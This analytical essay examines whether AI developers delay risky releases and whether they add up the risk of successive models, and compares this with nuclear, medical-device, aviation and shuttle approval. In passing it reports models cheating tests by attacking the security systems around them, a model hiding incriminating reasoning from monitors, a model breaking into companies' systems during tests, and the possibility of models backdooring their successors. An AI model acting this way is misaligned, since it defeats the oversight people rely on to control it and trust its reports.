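One explanation is that the safety frameworks worked. The best evidence is that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August under its rules for Critical models, before it was sure that Astra was one. Public embarrassment over Astra did not prompt the pause.

The frameworks explain the other cases less well. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, before Astra had received its Critical designation. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, and Amodei presents the company's delays as choices that fit its mission, not as policy requirements. The rules also changed in response to events. After the break-in, OpenAI introduced the requirements for restarting its largest run.

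A second possibility is that incidents forced the companies to act. Most of the delays came after July, which fits this explanation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave the Hugging Face break-in and the growing speed of AI research done with AI as the two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the break-in had been its own.

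His later statement that no incident caused the six-week delay is consistent with this. He was denying that a particular security problem had prompted the decision, but the summer's events could still have changed how much risk he was willing to accept. Those events do not explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos, because it did so in the spring, based on what the model could do in tests.

Companies may also have had less to lose from delay in 2026. In the terms used earlier, a company gains from waiting if *spH*, its own share of the expected harm it prevents, is greater than *C*, what it loses by waiting. Several things may have lowered *C*. Anthropic had a lead when it held Mythos back, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had other products to sell. Both were also slowing some of their work in the second half of the year, and a company loses less ground when its main rival is waiting too.

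Incidents affect the other side of the comparison by raising the company's estimate of the danger. They may also raise *s*, since a company that has already had a serious incident can expect less patience from courts and regulators after another. Amodei also argued that waiting had become more useful because today's models give researchers plenty to study. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones could go wrong.

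OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra six days after Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz later considered clearly the best model on the market. The decision is the best available test of whether companies delay releases only when they have little to lose. OpenAI held back despite a strong competitive reason to respond with a better model, although it may also have feared that customers would not want an agent that exceeds its authority. The case is therefore good evidence against the idea that companies delay only when they are ahead, but weaker evidence that they would delay over a risk their customers do not notice.

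Incidents probably explain more of the delays after July than the written rules do, while a comfortable lead made the Mythos decision easier. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances that are not obvious (thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The US Commerce Department imposed one restriction in 2026, ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*.

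### The approvals nobody hears about

These cases cannot show how often companies put safety first, because the public does not see a representative sample of their decisions. A company has good reasons to announce a costly delay. But if a reviewer asks for two more weeks, the chief executive refuses, and nothing bad happens, the company has little reason to disclose it, and the launch looks like any other to outsiders.

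Suppose that reviewers raised serious doubts about 40 releases in a year. The companies delayed 8 of them and launched the other 32, and 2 of those launches went visibly wrong. If the public heard only about the 8 delays and the 2 failures, the companies would seem to have delayed 80% of the releases their reviewers doubted, when they had actually delayed 20%.

The known cases of companies going ahead despite safety concerns became public through users or a former employee. Users noticed within days that an update to GPT-4o was too flattering, and OpenAI disclosed only afterward that some testers had been uneasy. If the update had been slightly less flattering, their doubts would probably have remained private. The Indian test became public because a former employee talked to a newspaper. Companies can also keep test findings private. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September that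 its Gemini AI had broken into three companies' systems during tests in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

The sample could also be biased in the opposite direction, because companies probably postpone many launches by a few days to repair a filter and never mention it, having announced no date. Anthropic's restriction on internal use of a frontier model might have stayed unknown if Amodei had not wanted an example for his essay. Estimates of how often companies wait will be too low if they count only scandals and too high if they rely on company announcements.

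To find the true rate, an outsider would need a list of every release that reviewers examined, including the uneventful ones. For each release, the list would need to show the planned date, the reviewers' recommendation and the decision, all recorded before anyone knew how the launch would turn out. OpenAI's staff can request part of this information for individual models, but no company is known to publish the information for all its releases.

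## Do reviews add up the risks of successive releases?

AI companies usually review one model at a time and do not add up the risks of successive releases. None appears to publish an estimate of the combined risk from all its releases. Anthropic comes closest, with periodic reports that cover every model it offers to the public, but it rates the risks in words and gives no total.

*Cumulative risk* is the total risk from all releases over a stated period. It can grow large even if each release is fairly safe, because many small risks add up or because each model is slightly riskier than the one before.

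### How small risks become large

Suppose a company releases *n* models, each with a probability *p* of causing a severe failure, and that the failures are independent, so that one does not make another more or less likely. The chance that a particular model does not fail is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

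If each of twenty releases carries a 0.5% risk of severe failure, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. A reviewer might reasonably approve any one of these releases, but a board that had to approve all twenty in advance would be accepting almost a one-in-ten chance of a severe failure.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from one release to the next, but it may rise. Suppose reviewers approve a new model if it is at most 10% riskier than the last one. After ten such steps, the risk could be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its starting level. A risk that began at 0.5% would then be about 1.3%, even though every model passed review. If the risk kept rising at this rate through all twenty releases, the last would carry a risk of about 3%, and the chance of at least one failure across the twenty would be about 25%.

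Risk can drift upward without anybody relaxing a rule on purpose, because a 10% increase is hard to detect. If one model's filter misses 5% of dangerous requests and the next model's misses 5.5%, reviewers who test each with 1,000 prompts would probably find no significant difference, since the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. Reviewers who compare each model only with the one before it could honestly reach the same finding for ten releases in a row.

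### Why simple addition can mislead

The figure of 9.5% depends on assumptions that rarely hold for AI models, including that their failures are independent. A company's models often have the same filters, similar training data and the same security team, so one flaw could affect them all. If all twenty models could fail only through one shared flaw, the chance of at least one failure would be 0.5%. If the failures could never happen together, it would be 10%. A reviewer who doesn't know how the failures are related can only say that the total is between 0.5% and 10%. Even 0.5% is not entirely reassuring, because a shared flaw would affect every model at once.

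Anthropic disclosed a shared flaw of this kind in August 2026. Its filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the added risk may have been modest. Anthropic released several models during those eleven months, and adding a separate risk for each would have counted the same flaw several times. Reviews of individual models were unlikely to find the flaw because it was not in the models.

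A failure in one model can also make a later failure more likely. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* considered whether a misaligned model might poison the training data of its successors or hide backdoors in code to help them. If one did, the company could not make up for the bad release by withdrawing the model and launching a better one.

Another assumption is that every release adds to the risk, although a new model often replaces an old one. If 0.5% is the risk from a year of service and the company keeps only one model in service at a time, the total for the year is 0.5% however often it changes models. If it keeps four such models in service all year, the total is about 2%. In general, if each model has a yearly failure rate *r* and stays in service for *t* years, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

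1 − exp(−(*r*₁*t*₁ + *r*₂*t*₂ + …))

The rate *r* also depends on how many people use the model and what they use it for. Dividing the same customers among four models may add little risk. Doubling the number of customers using one model could double its risk, even without a new release.

A model's risk can change after launch. A developer can lower it by improving a filter that protects all its hosted models. But the risk can also rise as users find better ways to draw out the model's abilities, which is why OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. A total based on launch-day estimates could therefore be too high or too low.

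Because of these complications, the number of releases is a poor measure of cumulative risk. A useful total would have to start from all the models in service, the protections they share, and how heavily people use each model.

### Three reference points for the same models

A *reference point* is what a reviewer compares a new model's risk with: a fixed limit, the previous model, or what rivals already offer. Which one the reviewer uses can determine whether anyone notices risk building up over successive releases.

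In the earlier example, the company's first model has a risk of 0.5%, and each later model is 10% riskier than the one before. The table shows what happens under three rules if the company submits every model for review, even after a rejection. One rule sets a fixed limit of 1%. Another allows a model to be up to 10% riskier than its predecessor. The third allows a model to be as risky as the riskiest one that a rival sells. This limit starts at 0.8% and rises to 1.5% when a rival launches a riskier model just before the company's eighth review.

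| Model | Its risk | Fixed limit of 1% | Up to 10% above the previous model | No riskier than rivals' riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.50% | Pass | No predecessor | Pass |
| 6th | 0.81% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 8th | 0.97% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 9th | 1.07% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 11th | 1.30% | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The fixed limit stops the drift at the ninth model, while comparing each model with the previous one never stops it. The comparison with rivals rules out the sixth model but later allows the eleventh, which is about 60% riskier than the sixth, because of something another company did.

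A fixed risk limit on each model does not limit the total risk. The eight models that pass have a combined risk of about 5.6% if their failures are independent. A company that wanted to keep the total below 3% could release only the first four.

AI companies do use some fixed baselines, which keep last year's model from becoming the point of comparison for the next one. OpenAI judges how much a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons uses a baseline without generative AI, according to METR.

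However, these thresholds sort models into only a few levels. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model that barely reaches High gets the same label as one that falls just short of Critical, so the danger can rise a long way before the label changes. OpenAI can still require stronger safeguards for the more dangerous model, but no one can tell from the label that it should.

A company can also compare a model with a trend. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it rated the risk from automated AI research as low, partly because the model's ability to speed up the company's own research was "in line with current trends". But if the trend is steep, a model that follows it can be far more dangerous than one released a year earlier.

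Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also depends on a trend. One way to reach it is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because of automation, compared with both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that constant or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. The rule suits Anthropic's aim of detecting the start of rapid self-improvement, but it is less suited to detecting a company's gradually growing dependence on its own models.

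### When every company can point to the others

*Marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what already exists, is sometimes the right thing to consider, for instance when anyone can already download an equally capable model.

Anthropic argues more broadly in its current policy that society should look at the combined risk from all developers. If careful developers paused and left the least careful ones in front, the world could become less safe, and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

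The objection is that every company can make the same argument about the others. Suppose five companies each sell a model that could give a terrorist group the same crucial help. The chance of an attack is 2% a year if at least one of the models is available, and zero if none is. Any one company could withdraw its model without changing the risk, so each can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though together they have created the whole 2%. Adding up the five marginal risks gives zero, and treating the models as five separate risks of 2% gives almost 10%. Only an assessment of all five models together would give the correct figure of 2%.

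Drift can also build up across companies. If the five companies take turns releasing models, and each new model is up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available, the tenth model could be about 2.6 times as risky as the riskiest model available at the start. Each company will have released only two of the ten models and can blame the rest of the increase on its rivals.

Anthropic partly answers the objection by also reporting absolute risk, which the *Risk Report* defines as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Each of the five companies in the example would then have to report an absolute risk of 2%, even though its marginal risk was zero. But the measure is hypothetical and would understate the real total if Anthropic's rivals were less careful.

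Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk rivals have already created. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) considered such candour the key aim of the new reports, but described the policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

The policy does not require Anthropic to stop if it admits that the absolute risk is high. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic's case for proceeding rests partly on marginal risk, the company must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. However, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can use their veto only if marginal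 risk "plays a major role" in the decision, so executives could avoid a veto by treating the comparison with competitors as a minor part of their case.

### What triggers a new assessment?

A company can limit drift by reassessing its models at intervals that do not depend on the size of each change. The rules vary in how well they do this.

| Rules | What triggers a new assessment | What a company may reuse | A document covering all models in use? |
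|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, an unexpectedly large gain in ability or a significant change in how people can use a model | Safeguards from earlier releases; reports that still apply | None published |
| Anthropic | Three to six months since the last Risk Report, or a significantly more capable model | Analysis of similar models; existing safeguards | Yes, the Risk Report, for public models and some internal ones |
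| Google DeepMind | Regular tests of its most powerful models | Little published detail | None published |
| EU Code of Practice | A new model, or reason to doubt that an earlier assessment still holds | Some evidence from a "similarly safe or safer" model | Not required; reports cover particular models |

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, modest, expected increases in ability could add up across updates without a full review until the next frontier model. Fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases and could consider how much a model has changed in total, but the framework does not require it to.

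OpenAI's legal framework handles accumulated changes better. The company has to update a model's European safety report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses or integrations that increase the risk, or a serious incident. At the six-monthly check, OpenAI can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed since the last update. Because changes are measured from the last update, ten small ones could together require a new report even if none would on its own.

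The exemption for a model with a more capable successor due within a month is harder to defend. The older model may stay in service long after that, gaining users while people discover new jailbreaks, and a report on the new model might not cover those risks.

The last exemption, from the EU Code of Practice, covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than another, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The reference model must have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out, and the company must know enough about it to make the comparison. The newer model qualifies if it scores no higher on relevant tests of dangerous ability, the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, and no known difference between the two would increase the risk. A model that qualifies does not need independent external evaluation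 for the risk in question.

This rule is stricter than one that lets each model be 10% riskier than the last, because the newer model should score no higher than the reference. It also saves evaluators from spending weeks on a smaller, weaker version of a model they have already tested. But the Code lets companies disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk, and a newer model that completes the full assessment can become the next reference. The reference model's risk could therefore still rise in small steps. The risk has to be judged acceptable in each full assessment, which should eventually stop the increase if the standard for "acceptable" stays the same.

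The Code's risk levels give some protection here. As quoted by METR, the Code requires companies to define measurable levels for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. But once a model reaches the highest level, the company has to define a higher one.

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in *effective compute* and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. In the February 2025 version, the company promised only regular tests of its most powerful models and of any that might show an exceptional increase in ability over previous ones. The sixfold threshold counts small increases in compute together, but an exceptional increase in ability is much easier to overlook if it comes in several small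 steps.

### Anthropic replaces its compute trigger

The first version of Anthropic's policy had a similar rule, requiring evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company completed one round three days late, according to its own review, and said the delay had allowed better tests. In October of that year it began requiring a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from later training instead.

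Anthropic explained that the three-month interval had forced its staff to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. This is a good reason to lengthen the interval, since hurried tests every three months could miss more than careful tests every six. But a longer interval allows more releases between assessments.

The compute trigger could catch small increases that added up, because it counted from the last comprehensive assessment. Suppose each new model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. After three models, compute would be about 3.4 times the level at the last assessment. The fourth would bring it to about 5.1 times, passing the limit of four and triggering an assessment, although no single step came near that limit. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. A small amount of additional training in cybersecurity could make a model more dangerous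 than a large amount in poetry would.

Anthropic's current policy has no compute trigger. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and an additional analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all models whose risks it has already analysed in public. Analyses in system cards count, so each new card can raise the capability level that the next model is compared with, and a series of modest improvements might never trigger an additional analysis. The regular Risk Report is the main protection against this, because it is due even if no model has made a large jump in capability.

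### Do the Risk Reports add up the risks?

In its first Risk Report, Anthropic assessed its activities as a whole instead of a single model. According to GovAI, the reports also cover models that are not publicly available if Anthropic determines that they could pose risks well above those of its public models. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so a review limited to releases would not have covered it.

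In each report, Anthropic must also discuss changes to its safeguards since the previous report and reconsider decisions it made in that period to use certain models internally. It must make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes to its safeguards do not significantly increase the risk. No other developer is known to publish a comparable account of all its models.

Still, Anthropic does not add up the risks in the sense of the earlier formula. It introduced the reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", according to its policy updates, but the February report gave these ratings:

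| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research in key fields | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic concluded from these that the risk was low in each category and that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". But ratings such as "very low" and "low" can't be added up. The total risk would be about 4% if each of the four ratings stood for a 1% chance of catastrophe, but negligible if each stood for one in a million. The report also focused on the most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and treated others more briefly. This is reasonable for dangers that depend on the best available model, but readers learn less about how the number of models or users affects the total.

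Ratings in words can also obscure how much risk rises from one release to the next. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. For Mythos Preview, announced in April, it again called the overall risk from misalignment very low, "but higher than for previous models", and warned that it would have to speed up work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August it changed the rating to low. Readers can tell that the risk rose because Anthropic said so, but they cannot tell whether it rose by 10% or tenfold.

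The August change did not come from adding up risks either. Anthropic attributed it to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A company-wide assessment was a good place to consider those incidents because they raised doubts about more than one model.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its risk rating of "very low", partly because of problems with the argument's rigour. METR did not claim that the risk was high. But this rating is one of the four assessments in the total, so the total is less reliable if the rating is poorly supported.

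Much of Anthropic's confidence also depended on earlier models. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Opus 4.6 was similar in training and behaviour to models that many people had used without signs of intentional misbehaviour. In a separate review of the risk of sabotage, METR agreed with Anthropic's rating but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

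A record of safe releases is evidence of safety, but only weak evidence about rare disasters. If each release had a 5% chance of severe failure, a company would still have about a 36% chance of completing twenty releases without one, so twenty safe releases cannot show that the risk is 0.5% rather than 5%. The record is also less relevant if each new model is more capable than the earlier ones. METR's evidence from public use became available only after Anthropic had decided to release the model.

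The reports can also miss recent releases. The August report came out on the 14th but covered models only up to 15 July, and Anthropic released Opus 5 between those dates. Mowshowitz (as thezvi) commented in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Under the current rules, a report can omit anything from the 30 days before its publication, and the next report may be six months away. A model released just after the cut-off could be in service for about seven months before a Risk Report had to cover it, although its system card would appear at launch.

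### Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol

Comparing a new model with the previous one can show that it behaves better in particular tests, as OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra do. Besides its higher refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in a test that OpenAI designed after the break-in at Hugging Face. The test gave each model extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In another test, Astra never tried to get around the block when an automated reviewer stopped an action.

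OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's coding work, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Together, these results are good evidence that Astra stays within its limits more often under the tested conditions. This is close to what a company needs to know when deciding whether to replace one model with another for the same users and the same work.

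The results are much weaker evidence of how dangerous Astra is in absolute terms. GPT-5.6 Sol was easy to improve on in the cheating test, since it attacked its surroundings 56% of the time. The test also ran without active cyber safeguards, so that rate does not describe normal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate of zero does not prove that it would never attack its surroundings. A model that makes no attempts in 100 runs, for example, could still have a true rate as high as about 3%.

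Astra can also do more damage when something goes wrong. In the jailbreak tests, it failed to refuse about a fifth as many forbidden requests as GPT-5.6 Sol. If each successful jailbreak of Astra were five times as useful to an attacker, the two models would be about equally dangerous on this measure. In the simulation, Astra's advantage would disappear if its serious misbehaviour were twice as harmful on average, or if people used it twice as much. OpenAI has not published figures that show how much worse a typical failure of Astra would be.

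Some of the improvement may also come from failures that are harder to see. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the monitors in the simulation relied partly on that reasoning, they could have raised fewer flags because Astra misbehaved less, because its misbehaviour was less visible, or both. But OpenAI's evidence of evasion came largely from tests that told Astra to evade the monitors, and the tests in which Astra left the security systems alone measured its actions. Better concealment is therefore unlikely to explain all of the improvement, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it explains.

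Comparing two models cannot establish the total risk from all of OpenAI's models. If Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, the total falls when Astra replaces Sol, but it rises when OpenAI keeps both in service and Astra attracts new users.

OpenAI's fixed threshold for Critical cyber ability also applied, so the company did not rely on this comparison alone. Astra would have looked like a straightforward improvement if judged only on alignment.

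### No published limit on the total

No AI developer appears to publish a limit on the combined risk of all its releases, and no group of developers appears to have agreed on one for the industry. Anthropic's recommendations for keeping catastrophic risk "reliably low" across the industry come closest, but they set no overall numerical limit, and the company says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Companies' fixed rules mostly apply to one model or one kind of danger at a time, whereas nuclear regulators also consider the combined effect of successive changes to a plant.

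One obstacle is that a company cannot add up risks it has not estimated in comparable terms. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, objected that the document specifies no level of assurance. One advisory group could take "sufficiently" to mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of severe harm and another a one-in-fifty chance, and neither would break the rule.

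Estimates of the risk of rare disasters are also very rough. If reviewers put the risk of a release at 0.5% but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the total risk from twenty independent releases could be anywhere from 1% to 64%. A company could meet almost any limit on total risk by choosing convenient estimates. But the same uncertainty undermines the approval of a single model, since a release that reviewers put at 0.5% could carry a risk of 5%.

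Someone would also have to divide an industry-wide limit among developers. If five developers had to keep their combined risk below 1% a year, an equal share would be about 0.2%, and a sixth could enter the market only if the others gave up part of their shares.

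## How do other industries approve changes that come one at a time?

When the owner of a US nuclear plant wants to change it, the regulator considers both the risk the change would add and the risk the plant already poses. Reviewers of medical devices and aircraft have often relied more on how closely a new product resembles an older one. NASA compared each new problem on the space shuttle with problems that earlier flights had survived. Such comparisons helped hide dangers in a hip implant, an airliner and two space shuttles.

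### Nuclear power

The owner of a nuclear plant may want to test a pump less often, or to keep a backup generator out of service for longer during repairs. Changes like these save money but can slightly raise the chance of an accident. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how an owner can use risk estimates to support such a request. The NRC issued the first version in July 1998. Owners don't have to follow the guide, but they still have to convince the NRC that the change is safe.

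The main measure is *core damage frequency*, the average rate at which analysts expect accidents to damage the reactor's core. To estimate it, they list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, a fire or an earthquake, and work out what else would have to fail for each event to damage the core. They then estimate how often each chain of failures would happen and add up these frequencies.

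The table gives the limits per million reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.)

| Increase in core damage frequency | Does the NRC consider the change? |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Yes, even if nobody has calculated the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | Only if the owner can reasonably show that the plant's total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Not normally |

If the total appears to be well above 100, the NRC expects the owner to look for ways to reduce the risk, even when the proposed increase is less than 1. A parallel set of limits, ten times lower, covers accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

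Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 70 per million reactor-years, and its owner proposes four changes over several years, each of which would add 8. The first three would raise the total to 78, 86 and then 94. The fourth would raise it to 102, so the owner would have to first make the plant safer in another way, or find a version of the change that adds less risk. If reviewers compared each change with the original plant instead, each would appear to raise the total from 70 to 78, and all four would pass.

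The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects a plant's risk model to include the effects of earlier changes. If some changes are not yet in the model, the owner should list them with the next request. For each change, the list should give the calculated increase in risk, the equipment affected, any measures the owner promised in return and any qualitative arguments. If the plant is close to a limit, the owner should also report the combined effect of past changes and the trend in risk.

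An owner can also propose several changes together, so that reductions in risk offset increases. But the owner should not use a reduction in risk from an unlikely event, such as an earthquake, to offset an increase from a fairly likely one, such as a ruptured steam generator tube. One reason is that an error in the earthquake estimate could make the package look safer than it is.

The NRC doesn't judge a change by its estimated risk alone. The change also has to preserve safety margins and several layers of protection, and the owner has to monitor its effects. The NRC describes the boundaries between its categories as approximate, because the estimates depend on many assumptions. Analysts cannot yet calculate, for instance, how much a badly run organisation adds to a plant's risk. When analysts are very uncertain about a change, the NRC expects the owner to introduce it slowly or in stages.

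Fifty changes that each added 0.9 per million could still add 45 per million together, and the owner would not have to calculate the plant's total for any of them, although the trend should be visible in the record of past changes. The guide also doesn't cover changes that owners can make without the NRC's approval. Its limits apply to each plant, not to the whole industry. If 100 reactors each had a core damage frequency of 100 per million, the chance of core damage at one or more of them would be about 1% a year.

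### Medical devices

Many medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process. The manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called a predicate. The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with a still older device, and the chain can go back to products sold before Congress introduced the system in 1976.

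In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced one such chain for the ASR, an implant in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. Its ancestry included 95 different devices. According to a passage from the article quoted on a blog about shoulder arthritis, some predicates in the 510(k) system are no longer in use because patients did badly with them, and many were never assessed for safety and effectiveness.

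A manufacturer can also claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices. A new implant could therefore combine a cup like one product's with a ball like another's, even if no one had studied how the two worked together in patients.

The FDA cleared the ASR implant although nobody had shown it to be safe and effective. In Australia's national registry of joint replacements, its high rate of repeat operations became evident after nine months and then rose sharply. Researchers quoted by RAPS, a professional society for specialists in medical regulation, concluded that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem. A trial would have compared patients who had the ASR with patients who had other implants, whereas the FDA's review compared the implants' designs.

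Infection Control Today reported that a device could still serve as a predicate for new devices after its manufacturer had voluntarily recalled it, unless the FDA had ordered its removal or a court had found it misbranded or misrepresented.

In 2011, before the ASR study came out, an Institute of Medicine committee reviewed the 510(k) process at the FDA's request. It concluded that the process could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was similarity to any previously cleared device, and recommended replacing it. The FDA responded that the process should be kept but that it was open to improvements. In 2016, the FDA required manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements to use its stricter route, premarket approval. Even that route does not always require randomised trials, as Redberg had warned in a news release from her university (UCSF, 2013).

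The FDA had some reason to keep the process, since many new devices differ only slightly from older ones, and a full clinical trial for each could delay useful improvements without making patients much safer. The Institute of Medicine's committee objected that similarity to an older device is only as reassuring as the evidence about that device, and that for many older devices there was little evidence. The committee did not claim that devices cleared this way were generally unsafe.

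### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first 737 MAX by amending an existing certificate. The MAX was the 12th derivative of an airliner that first flew in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Under an amended certificate, the review concentrates on what has changed, so engineers don't have to prove again that every old part is safe.

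The danger came from how a change affected the rest of the aircraft. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS on two flights, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 189 people in Indonesia and 157 in Ethiopia, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

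Later in 2019 an international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, criticised the piecemeal assessment. It found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function, and that Boeing had not updated them when the software changed. The panel recommended that regulators consider how a change affects the whole aircraft.

Boeing also had commercial reasons to make the changes look small. Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient rival, the A320neo, and airlines would save money if their 737 pilots could fly the MAX without simulator training. According to a 2013 Boeing record found by House investigators, emphasising MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and more training. Companies have an incentive to describe their changes as small when smaller changes get a lighter review.

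The House investigation identified production pressure as one of five main factors, according to JURIST. Its final report blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, Boeing's management for a lack of transparency and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the final report, so its verdict on blame is not neutral. But the international panel, which had no stake in American politics, also found serious gaps in the review.

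A derivative design can be safer than a new one, because airlines have already found many of its faults. The 737's long record was good evidence about the parts and procedures that stayed the same, but much weaker evidence about new software that could move the controls.

### Challenger and Columbia

NASA's managers knew about the faults that destroyed two space shuttles, and in both cases they had approved earlier flights with the same fault.

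The fault on Challenger was in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its solid rocket boosters. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on several earlier flights, which the design did not allow for. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk ("An Accident Rooted in History", a chapter of the commission's report).

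The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) later described how engineers concluded after the first erosion that the joint could tolerate the damage, and how their conclusion became a precedent. When erosion happened again, they took it as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted. More serious damage then became part of NASA's "experience base", against which engineers judged the next case.

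In January 1985, a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights on the pad, and gas got past the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second. Engineers saw that they needed data on how cold affected erosion. But the second ring was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return, so nobody hurried to collect it. A year later, forecasters predicted even lower temperatures for Challenger's launch.

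Thiokol's engineers recommended delaying Challenger's launch in a teleconference the evening before. The call had 34 participants, lasted two and a half hours and ended with a decision to fly. The engineers could not prove that the cold was dangerous, because nobody had done the tests. Reviewers had earlier accepted the O-rings on incomplete evidence, but the engineers needed strong evidence to reverse that judgement. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died.

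The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions for a decade. She recalled in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) that she had expected to find misconduct, because the commission's report seemed to describe managers who broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. But when she examined three of the most controversial supposed violations, she found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. She concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct", and called the process behind it the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people in an organisation accept one small departure from a standard, then a slightly larger one, until they no longer see a departure.

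If Vaughan is right, stricter enforcement of NASA's rules would not have prevented the accident, because the reviewers were already following them.

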